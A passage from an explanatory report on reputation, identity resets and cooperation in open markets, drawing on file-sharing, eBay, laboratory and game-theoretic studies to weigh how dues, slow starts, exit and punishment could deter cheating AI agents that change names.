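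But the operator's total income is what counts. An operator that runs a thousand single-purchase agents one after another under the same name pays dues once and then makes 999 deals as a veteran. If it gives each agent its own name, it pays dues a thousand times. Dues therefore give operators a reason to keep one name, even if the software behind it changes daily.

### File-sharing networks

The file-sharing networks of the early 2000s had many features of an agent market. Users fetched files from each other's computers, more than 100,000 of them could be online at once, the average computer stayed for minutes, and new names were free. Most users took files without sharing any. *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) cites a 2000 measurement of the Gnutella network in which about 70 per cent of users shared no files, and a 2005 measurement in which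 85 per cent shared none.

*Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) models a file-sharing network whose users differ in generosity. A user shares files if its generosity exceeds the cost of sharing. That cost is 1 divided by the fraction of users who contribute, since fewer contributors each carry more of the load. If generosity is spread evenly between 0 and 5, for example, 72 per cent of users can contribute, because the cost is then about 1.4 and 72 per cent of users are more generous than that. If the most generous user scores below 4, the cost always exceeds some contributors' generosity, and they drop out until nobody shares.

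A network can support contributions by giving free-riders worse service. When names are free, however, free-riders can return as newcomers, so the penalty has to fall on everyone who joins. Stoica, Feldman and colleagues (2006) found that penalising all newcomers works in many scenarios and that performance suffers significantly only when turnover is high. This agrees with the dues formula, although users in this model contribute out of generosity and the penalty is poor service instead of a payment to veterans. Because the two models share so few assumptions, their agreement gives the result some support.

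Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, simulated different ways of treating strangers. Receiving a file added 7 to a user's score, and providing one subtracted 1. In the standard set-up, a third of the 100 simulated users always helped, a third never did, and a third decided whether to help another user based on how much that user had given relative to what they had taken. Users tended to switch to whichever strategy was scoring best. In the tests where new names were free, users who never helped changed their names after every transaction.

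When the reciprocating users helped all strangers, cooperation collapsed completely. Refusing all strangers worked if everyone could see a shared record, but it failed if users remembered only their own dealings, because two reciprocators who refused each other at first never began to cooperate. Refusing strangers also failed with shared records when nobody in the initial population helped unconditionally. Dues avoid this deadlock because the newcomer cooperates in its first round, even though it fares badly, and this gives it a record.

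The most successful policy was adaptive, with each user keeping a running tally of what strangers had recently given and taken and helping the next stranger in proportion. If strangers had provided 3 services and consumed 7, a newcomer got help with a probability of 3/7. When users shared their records, this policy did as well as refusing all strangers, as long as fewer than about 10 per cent of users left each round, and it did much better than refusing them when records were private.

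Feldman and colleagues present the adaptive policy as a way to discourage whitewashing without charging newcomers a fee. It doesn't overturn Friedman and Resnick's theorem, because whenever strangers have behaved well for a while, a new name gets good treatment, and a calculating operator then has a reason to cheat and come back. The simulated users may not have exploited this incentive as a determined operator would, since they learned by copying successful strategies and many of them started as unconditional helpers. The policy can still spare newcomers mistreatment when few of them are cheats.

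The evolutionary model in Feldman and Chuang (2005), *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, gives a much more pessimistic estimate of the loss. Strategies with above-average payoffs spread through the population. In each meeting, one player can give up $c$ to give the other a benefit of $b$. Discriminators help anyone whose last recorded act was to help, and help strangers with probability $p$. Whitewashers never help and always appear as strangers. If half the players start with a good reputation, discriminators can drive out whitewashers only if $p$ is below one half, and even then they don't always succeed.

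When nearly everyone is a discriminator and all their records are known, the condition simplifies to

$$p < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{c}{b}\right).$$

With $b = 2c$, discriminators may help strangers with a probability $p$ of at most a quarter. Once the whitewashers have gone, the average payoff settles at $p(b-c)/2$, compared with $(b-c)/2$ if everyone always helped. The group therefore gets at most a quarter of the payoff it could have had, whereas dues reduce the payoff by only a few per cent when members stay for tens of rounds.

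The difference comes largely from what the record contains. Feldman and Chuang use image scoring, the first-order record from the previous section, which treats refusing a stranger the same as cheating a partner in good standing. A discriminator who turns away a stranger gets a bad score, so the next discriminator refuses it and gets a bad score too, and so on. Under the dues strategy, the record shows that the partner was a newcomer and that dues were permitted that round, so a veteran keeps its good standing after collecting them. The threshold of one half also depends on the starting scores. If everyone starts with a good score, discriminators can win even with $p$ above one half, and if everyone starts with a bad one, whitewashers always win.

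### Records, partners and stakes

Friedman and Resnick assume that the public history is complete and correct, and they set aside whether people report truthfully. On eBay the founder had to urge users to leave negative comments, apparently because they feared getting one in return. When people fail to report cheating, honest newcomers face heavier dues. If one member in ten leaves each round, $q$ has to rise from 0.58 to 0.73 when one cheat in five goes unrecorded, and the group's loss grows from 5.3 to 6.6 per cent. If more than about 41 per cent of cheats go unrecorded, even collecting dues at every opportunity doesn't deter cheating.

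Random pairing matters even more, because it prevents newcomers from choosing whom they pay. In an open market, an operator could have its new agent pay dues to a veteran that it also owns, and lose nothing. Veterans might also compete for business by waiving newcomers' dues. The dues strategy treats that leniency as a breach, but members would have to punish it by shunning the veteran, and they would be reluctant to do that if its prices were good.

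Choosing partners can also help cooperation. Feldman and Chuang consider players who copy their partner's last move and cooperate with strangers some of the time. Such players cannot become established among whitewashers if everyone meets at random. With the payoffs used here, they can if more than half of their encounters are with each other. Agents that can find each other through a directory or a shared operator could manage that, although whitewashers who got into the group could still exploit them.

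The last assumption is that every deal has the same stakes. At a turnover of one in ten, a returning cheat loses 1.71 on average under the heaviest dues in the basic strategy, which is more than the ordinary gain of 1 from cheating. But cheating on a deal ten times as large gains 10. An agent could pay its dues on one-cent forecasts, become a veteran, and cheat on the first large order it receives, and its next set of dues would again be in cents. Dues protect a market only if they grow with the size of the deals that veterans can get.

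Friedman and Resnick observe that when members differ in what they stand to gain, the best single level of dues keeps some honest members out and still fails to deter others from cheating regularly. Entry fees have the same problem when members differ in wealth. If each member can hold only one irreplaceable name, the group doesn't need to charge newcomers dues or fees, and differences in payoff no longer drive anyone away.

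## What people do when they can erase their record

Under Friedman and Resnick's dues rule, veterans treat newcomers just badly enough that nobody gains by cheating and starting again under a new name. Real buyers may be more lenient. Data from real markets can rarely show whether they are, because outsiders can't tell when an old name and a new one belong to the same person. Wibral (2014), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, avoided this problem by running small markets in a laboratory, where the computer logged every change of identity.

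### A market with erasable ratings

The 288 participants, all undergraduates in Bonn, played in groups of six buyers and six sellers for 20 rounds. In each round the computer paired buyers with sellers at random, never matching the same two people in consecutive rounds. Each player began the round with 10 points, and the buyer could send the seller any number of them. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the seller decided how much to send back. If a buyer sent 10 and the seller returned 15, the buyer finished with 15 and the seller with 25. A seller who returned nothing finished with 40. As in the weather sale, the buyer had to pay first and had no remedy if the seller returned nothing.

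After each deal the buyer had to rate the seller as good, neutral or bad, and the next buyer saw the seller's latest rating and rating totals. In eight groups, sellers kept their ratings throughout. In eight others, a seller could wipe them for free at the start of any round, and the buyer then saw only the label "new player". Wibral added one buyer and one seller in each of rounds 4, 8 and 13, so that a "new player" could be either a real newcomer or a seller who had wiped their ratings. Players knew that newcomers would arrive but not when or how many. Another eight groups played without ratings.

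| | Permanent ratings | Erasable ratings | No ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points sent by buyers (of 10) | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyers' average return on points sent | 61% | 36% | 16% |
| Buyers' income per round | 14.49 | 12.33 | 11.07 |
| Sellers' income per round | 19.58 | 19.67 | 19.25 |

When sellers could erase their ratings, buyers trusted them less and sellers returned less money. Buyers sent nothing in 15 per cent of rounds, compared with 8 per cent when ratings were permanent. Trading data from real markets seldom show this loss because they don't record purchases that never happened. Sellers who received money kept all of it 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when ratings were permanent. Sellers' average income hardly changed, so buyers bore nearly all of the loss.

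The evidence for these drops is moderate, since each condition had only eight groups. Comparing group averages gives a p-value of 0.09 for the amounts sent and 0.06 for the returns. Groups with erasable ratings also differed widely. Buyers lost 6 per cent on what they sent in the worst group and made 81 per cent in the best, as much as in the best group with permanent ratings.

The pattern recurred in a simpler game, in which buyers chose only whether to buy and sellers only whether to ship. When histories were erasable instead of permanent, the share of buyers who bought fell from 81 to 67 per cent, and the share of paid sellers who shipped fell from 88 to 69 per cent. Buyers who met a seller with no history bought 96 per cent of the time when histories were permanent and 52 per cent of the time when they were erasable.

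### When sellers reset, and why it paid

Sellers who could erase their ratings did so in 28 per cent of rounds, mostly when a new identity would bring them more points. A seller with one more bad rating than good ones received 3.29 points on average, while a "new player" received 4.88. Of the sellers who were one bad rating behind, 86 per cent reset, and they accounted for 63 per cent of all resets. Another 25 per cent of resets came from sellers with equal numbers of good and bad ratings, who received almost exactly as much as new players.

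Some sellers seem to have built a good reputation in order to exploit it. When a seller kept a name for several rounds, buyers made a profit at first and a loss in the name's final round. Wibral cites a field study by Ginger Jin and Andrew Kato that found the same pattern on eBay, where several sellers of baseball cards built good records and then failed to deliver on many simultaneous auctions. Gatta and colleagues make this sequence the central problem of their model of AI agents.

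The label "new player" soon became a bad sign, because 90 per cent of the sellers who carried it after the first round had just wiped their ratings. Buyers lost 10 per cent on what they sent these sellers but made a 40 per cent profit on what they sent genuine newcomers. Buyers couldn't tell the two apart, so they sent new names 4.88 points, compared with 7.38 when ratings were permanent. Honest newcomers were therefore trusted less at first, as Friedman and Resnick's theory predicts.

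But the dues were too low to deter cheating. In the theory, a new name fares no better than a bad one, whereas in these markets it fared much better. The deterrence condition shows how far short the dues fell. A seller with one more good rating than bad received 6.79 points, which the experimenter tripled to about 20. Sellers with a record gave buyers an average profit of 52 per cent, so a seller who matched them would return about 10.3 points. A seller who kept everything would therefore end up with 10.3 points more.

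A seller who cheated and then reset received about 1.9 points less in the next round. Honest sellers kept roughly 1.5 points for every point sent, so the reset lowered the seller's earnings by about 2.8 points. One good rating brought the new name back to where the old one had been. After that, the seller was only a couple of good ratings behind where it would have been without cheating, and each rating was worth about 0.2 points sent per round. It would take about twelve more rounds to lose the rest of what it had gained by cheating, and many sellers had fewer than twelve rounds left.

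When ratings were erasable, sellers who collected more bad ratings than good earned more per round than the other sellers (20.74 versus 18.39). When ratings were permanent, the two groups earned about the same (19.75 and 19.22).

Given the average returns, buyers would have done best to send nothing to sellers with new names. But if they had all done so, no honest newcomer could have earned a rating, because a rating required a deal. The same deadlock stopped reciprocating users from starting to cooperate in the file-sharing simulations.

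### Why some cooperation survived

The amount of honesty that remained is surprising if cheating paid, and some of it did not depend on ratings. Buyers in the markets without ratings still sent half their points and made a 16 per cent profit, which is close to the average in a review of 162 similar experiments that Wibral cites. In the last round, when a rating could no longer matter, 11 of the 34 sellers who received money gave buyers a profit of 50 per cent or more. Purely selfish players would have sent and returned nothing in any of the three conditions, because they would have expected cheating in the last round and reasoned backwards from it.

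The ratings also seem to have helped buyers. A reset erases bad ratings but can't create good ones, so buyers could still learn something from a good record. Roughly half the sellers reset rarely or never and gave buyers comparatively high returns, while the others reset often and returned little. Buyers could favour the first group once a few ratings had accumulated.

Permanent ratings raised buyers' returns from 16 to 61 per cent, but erasable ratings raised them only to 36 per cent. The gain from erasable ratings is also uncertain, with a p-value of 0.14 in a comparison of group averages and 0.05 to 0.09 in regressions.

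The two kinds of rated market differed only in whether sellers could erase their record, so the experiment isolates the effect of erasure better than a field study could. But it covers a narrow case, in which sellers used one name at a time, buyers had to leave a rating, nobody could forge ratings, and only cents were at stake.

The sellers could erase their record for free in every round, so their reset was already as cheap and fast as an AI agent's. AI agents may differ from the sellers more in baseline honesty. Tewolde's language models nearly always defected in one-off dilemmas, showing much less baseline honesty than the Bonn students. Models may also not trust partners without a history the way the students did.

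### What a good name is worth on eBay

An established eBay dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new names. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) report in *The value of reputation on eBay* that buyers were willing to pay more to the established name, by 8.1 per cent of the selling price. Because the lots were matched, better goods can't explain the difference. Wibral points out that it may still include the loyalty of repeat customers.

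Losing 8.1 per cent on each sale under a new name would probably deter an established dealer from a single theft. Suppose the dealer takes a buyer's money and ships nothing. If the item would have cost the dealer half its price, cheating earns the dealer an extra 50 per cent of the price. The dealer then starts again under a new name and loses 8.1 per cent on each sale until the new name is as good as the old one. These losses outweigh the gain only if rebuilding the reputation takes at least seven sales of the same size, and an established dealer would probably need more than seven.

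A seller who cheats twenty buyers at once, before any of them can leave a rating, gains twenty times as much but still has to replace only one name. To deter this, a new name would have to take about 124 sales to catch up with the old one. The baseball-card sellers cheated this way, and an AI agent could take thousands of orders before the first buyer notices that nothing has arrived. The premium on a good name protects buyers only if ratings arrive faster than orders.

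The premium needed to deter cheating also depends on how much the seller saves by cheating. A seller that already has a weather forecast gains almost nothing by withholding it, because another copy costs very little. Even a small premium would deter that. A seller that never had a forecast saves the whole cost of making one.

If newcomers have to accept lower prices for their first hundred sales, an agent that completes those sales in a minute gives up as much money as a person who takes a year. Speed does help an agent when the penalty is having to wait.

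Resnick and colleagues also compared relatively new sellers with and without bad ratings, and found that one or two bad ratings made no difference to what buyers would pay. One possible reason is that buyers already distrusted every new name, and so treated new names and those with bad ratings alike, as they should under the dues theory. Another is that buyers didn't check the ratings or didn't care about them. Either way, a seller with a short record had little to lose from a bad rating and didn't need to start again under a new name. The result comes from sales of one dealer's postcards, and buyers of expensive goods may read ratings more carefully.

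### Bad ratings, falling sales and exit

*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found that an established seller's sales grew by 5 per cent a week before its first bad rating and shrank by 8 per cent a week afterwards. If both rates held for ten weeks, the seller would end up with about a quarter of the sales it would have had without the rating. This loss is much larger than 8.1 per cent on price, so the first bad rating could deter a seller with a growing business.

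Bad ratings after a seller's first had much less effect, and they arrived 25 per cent faster than the first. Sellers may have taken less care once they had lost a clean record, which would fit the deterrence condition, since a seller with a bad rating has less income left to protect under that name. But buyers may also have become more willing to complain about a seller who already had a bad rating. The data show only the order of events, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

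Cabral and Hortacsu found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to disappear, and that sellers received more bad ratings than their lifetime average shortly before they did. These sellers may have cheated because they were about to leave, or they may have served customers badly because their businesses were in trouble. The study doesn't establish how many of them came back under another name.

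Plumbing firms in the telephone book are easier to track than eBay accounts. McDevitt (2011), in *Names and Reputations*, found that a residential plumbing firm whose record of complaints was one standard deviation above the mean was 133 per cent more likely than an average firm to change its name. Firms with longer track records were less likely to rename themselves or close, which fits Gatta and colleagues' model. Changing names is harder for a plumber, who has to reprint advertisements and find customers again, than for an AI agent, so resets should be more common among agents than among plumbers with the same level of complaints.

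### What barriers cost an open community

A group that can't recognise returning cheats might make entry harder for everyone. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis, websites that volunteers write together, on the hosting service Wikia that had suddenly begun requiring an account to edit. Accounts were free and needed no proof of identity, so signing up took a few minutes and attached a contributor's edits to a name. Hill and Shaw compared each wiki in the eight weeks before the change with the same wiki in the eight weeks after, allowing for its existing trend.

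In a typical wiki, requiring an account to edit cut the number of edits that other users later undid from 44 to 10 a week, or by 77 per cent. It also cut the number of edits that survived from 617 to 409, or by 34 per cent, so the rule stopped about six good edits for each bad one. Hill and Shaw estimate that the number of new contributors with accounts rose by 22 per cent, but that result disappears when they leave out the largest wikis.

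People who already had accounts also contributed less, even though the rule required nothing new of them. Their surviving edits fell by about 37 per cent. Hill and Shaw suggest that edits by outsiders, including poor ones, prompt regular members to improve a page. Friedman and Resnick's model can't represent this loss, because every newcomer in it joins.

The wikis' administrators had asked for the change or agreed to it, and there was no comparison group of wikis that kept open editing. A surge of vandalism might have led some administrators to act, although adjusting for each wiki's trend should account for part of that. The study covers only the first weeks, so it can't show whether stable names eventually build a stronger community. Hill and Shaw mention similar results elsewhere, including an unpublished Wikimedia Foundation study in which asking contributors to open accounts reduced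 overall output by 25 to 30 per cent.

These effects would probably differ in size for agents. Volunteers who wanted to correct a comma gained nothing by registering, whereas a program can open an account in a fraction of a second and its operator expects to profit. Requiring an account would probably keep out few agents, honest or not. A barrier that did burden operators would again affect both kinds, and whether it was worthwhile would depend on how much one act of cheating harms its victim. Hill and Shaw conclude that most communities should stay open because undoing a bad edit takes one click.

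A buyer who loses a dollar to a fraudulent seller can't undo the loss. A barrier might block six honest one-dollar deals for each fraud, just as the barrier on the wikis blocked six good edits for each bad one. Buyers would then come out ahead only if each honest deal was worth less than about 16 cents to them beyond its price.

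## Leaving a partner and starting again

A buyer can always stop dealing with a seller that has cheated it. This sanction needs no ratings, public register or barrier to entry, and much ordinary business relies on it. But it only hurts a seller that can't easily replace the buyer.

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008) model this case in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Members play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, and a pair stays together as long as both partners wish. Anyone without a partner gets a new one at random in the next round, and new partners know nothing of each other's past. A share α of the members leaves after each round regardless, so some partnerships end even though nobody cheated.

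If everyone cooperates from the first round and leaves any partner who defects, a cheat can exploit one partner after another. When nobody keeps records, leaving a victim works like changing names in the market with free names. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara prove that there is no equilibrium in which everyone cooperates in the first round of a partnership.

### Making the beginning costly

Their remedy is for both partners to defect for the first $T$ rounds of every new partnership and cooperate from then on. If either departs from this pattern, the other leaves. In a real market, the opening rounds would more likely be deals too small to earn much, such as a few one-cent forecasts before the first full-sized order.

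How long must the bad start be? A cheat in an established partnership gains $G$ now and must then go through the $T$ opening rounds with somebody new, earning 0 in each instead of 1. The loss counts only for as long as the old partnership would have lasted anyway. If one member in ten leaves after each round, both partners are still there a round later with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

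$$G \le 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots + 0.81^T.$$

In the dilemma used here, $G$ is 1. A cheat loses 0.81 from one opening round, which is too little to deter it, and 1.47 from two, which is enough.

| Gain from cheating once | Opening rounds needed | Income lost compared with full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 34% |
| 2 | 4 | 57% |
| 3 | 6 | 72% |
| 4 | 14 | 95% |
| more than 4.26 | no number is enough | – |

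The last column is high because a slow start also hurts honest members. At this turnover, partnerships last only about five rounds, and a member whose partner leaves for innocent reasons has to go through the slow start again. The loss is small only when partnerships are long. If one member in fifty leaves each round, the loss from two opening rounds is 8 per cent.

Two test orders won't deter a software agent from leaving a partner and starting again if it can complete both in a second and take a full order immediately afterwards. To be a deterrent, the test orders must replace full orders that the seller would otherwise have had. For example, if a buyer needs one forecast a day and buys only trivial ones for the first two days, the seller loses two days of full orders.

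Slow starts are one of several ways to make starting again less attractive. Ghosh and Ray (2023) list others in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*. New partners can exchange gifts that cost the giver more than they are worth to the receiver, such as lavish business dinners, or finding a new partner can take time. With the payoffs used here and a turnover of one in ten, members can cooperate from the first round if somebody without a partner has at most a 38 per cent chance of finding one in any given round, which means waiting at least about 1.6 rounds on average. That delay may well be realistic for a worker looking for a job, but hardly for an agent that can query a directory in milliseconds.

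Whatever the device, Ghosh and Ray show that the best possible arrangement has to destroy the same amount of value. If $\delta$ is the weight a member gives to the next round, which here is the 0.81 chance that the partnership continues, a new partnership can be worth at most

$$1 - \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\,G$$

per round, or 0.77 in the example. The two-round start in the table does worse, at 0.66, because it punishes harder than it needs to. Partners could reach 0.77 by doing nothing in the first round, making a deal about 70 per cent of full size in the second and cooperating fully from the third.

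### Why partners would want to skip it

Two members who have just met have a good reason to skip the slow start. Even if they cooperate at once, each is still deterred from cheating, because everyone else would insist on a slow start with a partner who cheated and left. But every pair can reason the same way, and if they all skip the slow start, the deterrent is gone. Rachel Kranton identified this problem in *The formation of cooperative relationships* (1996), and found that it disappears if new partners are unsure enough how much the other values the future.

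Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, reach a similar answer. In their model some people are short-sighted and always cheat, so a patient player protects itself by proposing a small test before risking much on a stranger. They cite Aleem, who found that moneylenders in Pakistan gave new clients a "testing loan". In Joel Watson's models of "starting small", partners also begin with little at risk to learn whom they are dealing with. Watson takes what a partner could earn elsewhere as given, whereas Ghosh and Ray derive it from how everyone else behaves.

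Oddly, cooperation therefore depends on there being many short-sighted players. In the simplest version of the model, where partners can only cooperate fully or not at all, fewer than half of the people looking for a partner can be patient, given the payoffs used here. If half were patient, somebody who cheated every new partner would earn 2 half the time, for an average of 1 per round, which is as much as cooperating forever. Screening out most of the bad agents in a market could in principle remove the caution that kept the rest honest.

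Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that bad types need not be there from the start. In one of their examples, each partner gets a payoff of 55 when both cooperate, and a member who cheats a cooperator gets 60. If 5 per cent of members leave each round, a stable population contains nearly nine in ten members who cooperate immediately and a minority who defect once before they are willing to cooperate. The minority exploits the others and loses them as partners, but everybody averages about 54, compared with about 50 if all members waited one round before cooperating. The average is higher because the risk of meeting an exploiter makes starting again unattractive and most pairs cooperate immediately.

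There is some evidence that people behave as these models assume. Ghosh and Ray cite a study of Kenyan rose exporters who had to cut deliveries during political violence and cut them less for clients they had supplied longer. In an experiment by Brown, Falk and Fehr, which Bernard, Fanning and Yuksel (2017) describe, people cooperated more when they could recognise partners from previous rounds. The experimenters argue that recognition let people punish a partner by ending a relationship worth keeping.

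### When easy exit helps the honest

So far, easy exit has helped cheats. Evolutionary biologists and psychologists have often argued that it hurts them, because honest members can leave too. Honest members leave cheats and stay with each other, so the members looking for a partner at any moment are mostly cheats, who then mostly meet each other.

In *Principles of cooperation across systems*, Aktipis (2015) describes her simulations of a rule she calls Walk Away, under which an agent cooperates with its partner but leaves if the partner defects. The rule requires no reputation and no memory of earlier partners, yet it beat every other strategy in her simulation, including tit for tat, which stays and copies the partner's last move. In a later version, groups shared the proceeds of a common project. Cheats dominated early on, but in most of the settings she tried, cooperators eventually took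 over if they refused to stay in groups where more than half the members were cheats. Aktipis reports that Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo also found that leaving cheats promotes cooperation more than staying and responding in kind.

The effect is easy to reproduce with the dilemma used here. Suppose half the members are honest and follow Walk Away, the other half are cheats who always defect, and anyone without a partner finds one immediately. If members stay for 100 rounds on average, an honest pair lasts about 50, so honest members rarely need a new partner and cheats make up 88 per cent of those looking for one. A cheat then earns only 0.25 per round, and an honest member earns 0.75. If members stay for ten rounds on average, honest pairs break up so often that cheats make up only 70 per cent of those looking, and a cheat earns 0.61 per round against 0.39 for an honest member.

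Cheats do better than honest members, whatever their share of the population, unless honest partnerships last more than nine rounds on average. With longer partnerships, the two kinds can coexist. When honest partnerships last 100 rounds, the population settles at about 4 per cent cheats, but they make up roughly half of the members looking for a partner, so an agent there should expect a stranger to cheat it about half the time even though nearly everyone is honest.

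In *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Wu, Fu and Wang (2011) simulated players who moved to a new place on a grid after being exploited. They likewise found that players cooperated more when they played more rounds before switching strategies.

In 1993 Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar came to the opposite conclusion, that mobility makes cooperation harder to sustain unless organisms have some further defence against free-riders. In their model, a mobile cheat exploits one partner after another. Aktipis points out that her results and theirs are closer than they look, since in both cases cheats beat cooperators only when finding a new partner was easy. She attributes the different conclusions to the methods and to how pairs ended. Her pairs lasted until somebody left or something disrupted them, while Enquist and Leimar's also broke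 up once they reached a maximum length.

How search time and partnership length trade off can be worked out for a lone cheat among members who cooperate from the first round. Let a search take $S$ idle rounds and an honest partnership last $L$ rounds. An honest member earns $L/(L+S)$ per round over time, and the cheat earns $2/(1+S)$, because it gets one good round out of every partner. Honesty pays if

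$$L\,(S-1) > 2S.$$

A two-round search for a new partner is enough to deter cheating if partnerships last more than four rounds. If the search takes one round or less, no length of partnership is enough, and only a slow start or a pool already full of cheats can protect honest agents. Easy exit therefore helps cooperation where partnerships are long and newcomers are risky to deal with, but harms it where a cheat can quickly find a new partner who trusts it.

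Group size matters partly because agents can find new partners more quickly in a large market. *Reciprocal Exchange* (Kranton, 1996) concludes that large markets can destroy personal reciprocity even where it is the more efficient system. Group size also matters because victims remember who cheated them. In a group of ten, a cheat that keeps its name has nobody left who trusts it after nine victims. In a group of 1,000, it won't run out of victims during a ten-round stay. But if it takes a new name for each victim, it can cheat as easily in the group of ten as in the large one.

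Simulations in which players move around a network support the emphasis on search costs. Pires, Erovenko and Broom (2023) found in *Network topology and movement cost, not updating mechanism* that the cost of moving and the shape of the network affected cooperation far more than how successful strategies spread. Cooperation was most robust when every place was directly connected to every other, so being able to move anywhere does not by itself prevent cooperation.

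All the pair models above assume that each member has one partner at a time, so losing a partner makes room for the next. This may not suit software. An agent that can serve thousands of customers at once could have had the next customer anyway. If it cheats one customer, it gains 1 and loses all future trade with that customer, worth 4.26 in the example. The customer's threat to leave is then enough to deter cheating, even with no slow start. The threat fails if the operator can win the same customer back under a new name, which is more likely in a market with three sellers than in one with three thousand.

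### A lasting partner or a crowd of strangers

In a 2019 experiment with 384 undergraduates at Chapman University in California, Bigoni and colleagues tested whether people would rather deal with one partner or with many strangers. In each pair, one person could give up 6 points to help the other, and the roles alternated. Help raised the receiver's payoff from 3 to 15 points in a fixed partnership and from 3 to 18 in a group of 12 or 24 strangers, so the net gain from cooperation was 50 per cent larger among strangers. Each game lasted at least 16 rounds, with a 75 per cent chance of another round after that.

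Participants first played two games in each setting, then chose the setting for the last two games by majority vote. The computer assigned people to groups, so cooperators couldn't seek each other out. In theory, everyone should have voted for the large groups, which could sustain full cooperation even among less patient players.

In those last games, 39 per cent of the votes went to the large groups. Partners helped each other 86 per cent of the time and strangers 47 per cent. Partnerships also achieved a larger share of their possible gains (57 per cent against 45), although those possible gains were smaller. Only five large groups formed, so the figures for strangers are rough. One reason people avoided large groups is that cooperation among strangers requires everyone to help at the same time. If each stranger is as likely to help as not, there is about a 3 per cent chance that the other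 five potential helpers in a group of 12 all help in the first round.

The people who had received more help than they gave most strongly preferred large groups, while those they had exploited preferred a partnership. An open market of strangers may likewise attract cheats.

In half of the sessions, people also had tokens, as in the 2013 experiment on group size. In these sessions, 56 per cent of the votes went to large groups, strangers helped 68 per cent of the time, and large groups captured more of the gains than partnerships (67 per cent against 55). Groups that used the tokens half-heartedly did worse than partnerships.

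The experiment supports the general claim that a lasting relationship can substitute for a reputation. It doesn't test the threat to leave, because partners had to stay together for the whole game. If they could have switched partners quickly, the 86 per cent might well have been lower.

### What slow starts cost compared with dues

We can use the partnership models to quantify Friedman and Resnick's objection that slow starts waste more than dues do. The table uses the same dilemma and, for slow starts, the smallest loss that Ghosh and Ray's bound allows.

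| Turnover α | Average partnership (rounds) | Least loss with slow starts | Loss with dues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25 | 4% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 23% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 56% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | cheating always pays | 18% |

Part of the difference is that veterans gain half of what newcomers lose in dues, whereas in a slow start both partners lose.

The rest of the difference comes mostly from how often members have to pay dues. Friedman and Resnick observe that under their rule, a veteran keeps its good standing even if its partner misbehaves and disappears. Without records, the victim's next partner knows no more about it than about the cheat. At a turnover of one in ten, an honest member pays dues once in ten rounds under their rule, but without records it begins a new partnership about every five.

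Dues, however, require a complete and accurate public record and veterans who all apply the same rule. A slow start requires only the two partners, because each judges the other by their own past dealings, which no outsider can forge or delete. A cautious buyer can increase its orders in step with the trade it still expects to have with that seller.

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara note that players could cooperate sooner with a new partner if they could tell why it was free, for instance because its last partner had left the market. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* lets players write a letter for a partner with whom they have reached the cooperative phase. Nobody can check what the letter contains, but its existence shortens the phase before cooperation with the next partner. This works only if a letter is hard to get without having cooperated with someone,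 but an operator with two agents could have one write a letter for the other.

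## Punishment and expulsion in groups that are easy to leave

Walking away from a cheat works when members deal with each other in pairs. But some groups share a resource that everyone can use and somebody has to maintain, such as a database that several agents keep up to date. If an agent stops contributing because one member never does, it also hurts the members who do contribute. To avoid that, the group needs a penalty that affects only the member who doesn't contribute.

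A fine that the group collects before the offender can leave reduces $g$, the gain from cheating, whatever name the offender uses next. But the fine can't exceed what the group can seize. If the weather seller moves each payment to another account within seconds, the group can collect a fine only from a deposit the seller has left. Expulsion and public shaming work only by reducing what the offender can gain later, so they don't deter an offender who can return for free under a new name.

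### A project with four members

Economists study such groups with the public goods game. Four members each hold 20 tokens and decide at the same time how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every member, including those who put in nothing. A contributed token therefore returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor.

If everyone contributes everything, each member earns 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A member who withholds everything while the other three contribute everything keeps 20 and receives 24 from the project, for a total of 44, which is 12 more than it would have earned by contributing.

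Now suppose members see each other's contributions and can then give up some of their own tokens to reduce another member's income, which is called costly punishment. If each unit of punishment costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3, four units take 12 tokens from the free-rider and cancel its gain. The other three members can split the cost at about 1.33 tokens each.

In the table, the project still returns 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, but larger groups have to divide them among more members.

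| Members | Gain from withholding 20 tokens | Units needed to cancel it | Cost to each other member if all share it | Each member's gain per round from one more contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 1.33 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 17.3 | 5.8 | 0.53 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 19.7 | 6.6 | 0.07 | 0.3 |

In a group of 100, punishing a free-rider costs each member almost nothing if everybody takes part. But each member would rather leave it to the others, which economists call second-order free riding. In the group of four, a member might punish even if nobody else did, because if the offender then contributed, the punisher would pay 4 tokens once and gain 8 in every later round. In the group of 100, a lone punisher would pay 6.6 tokens and need about 21 rounds to earn them back. If one member in ten leaves after each round, the punisher and the offender will be together for only about four more rounds,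 so a lone punisher can earn back its tokens only in groups of up to about 20.

The small amount each punisher spends is also based on a group with only one free-rider. If one member in ten withholds everything, the number of free-riders grows with the group, and each contributor has to spend about 0.7 tokens per round on punishment even in a very large group.

### Fines among strangers

Selfish players would never pay to punish people they won't meet again. Since everyone could foresee this, nobody would contribute. Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested that prediction in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, where 112 students played the four-member game above for ten rounds with punishment and ten without.

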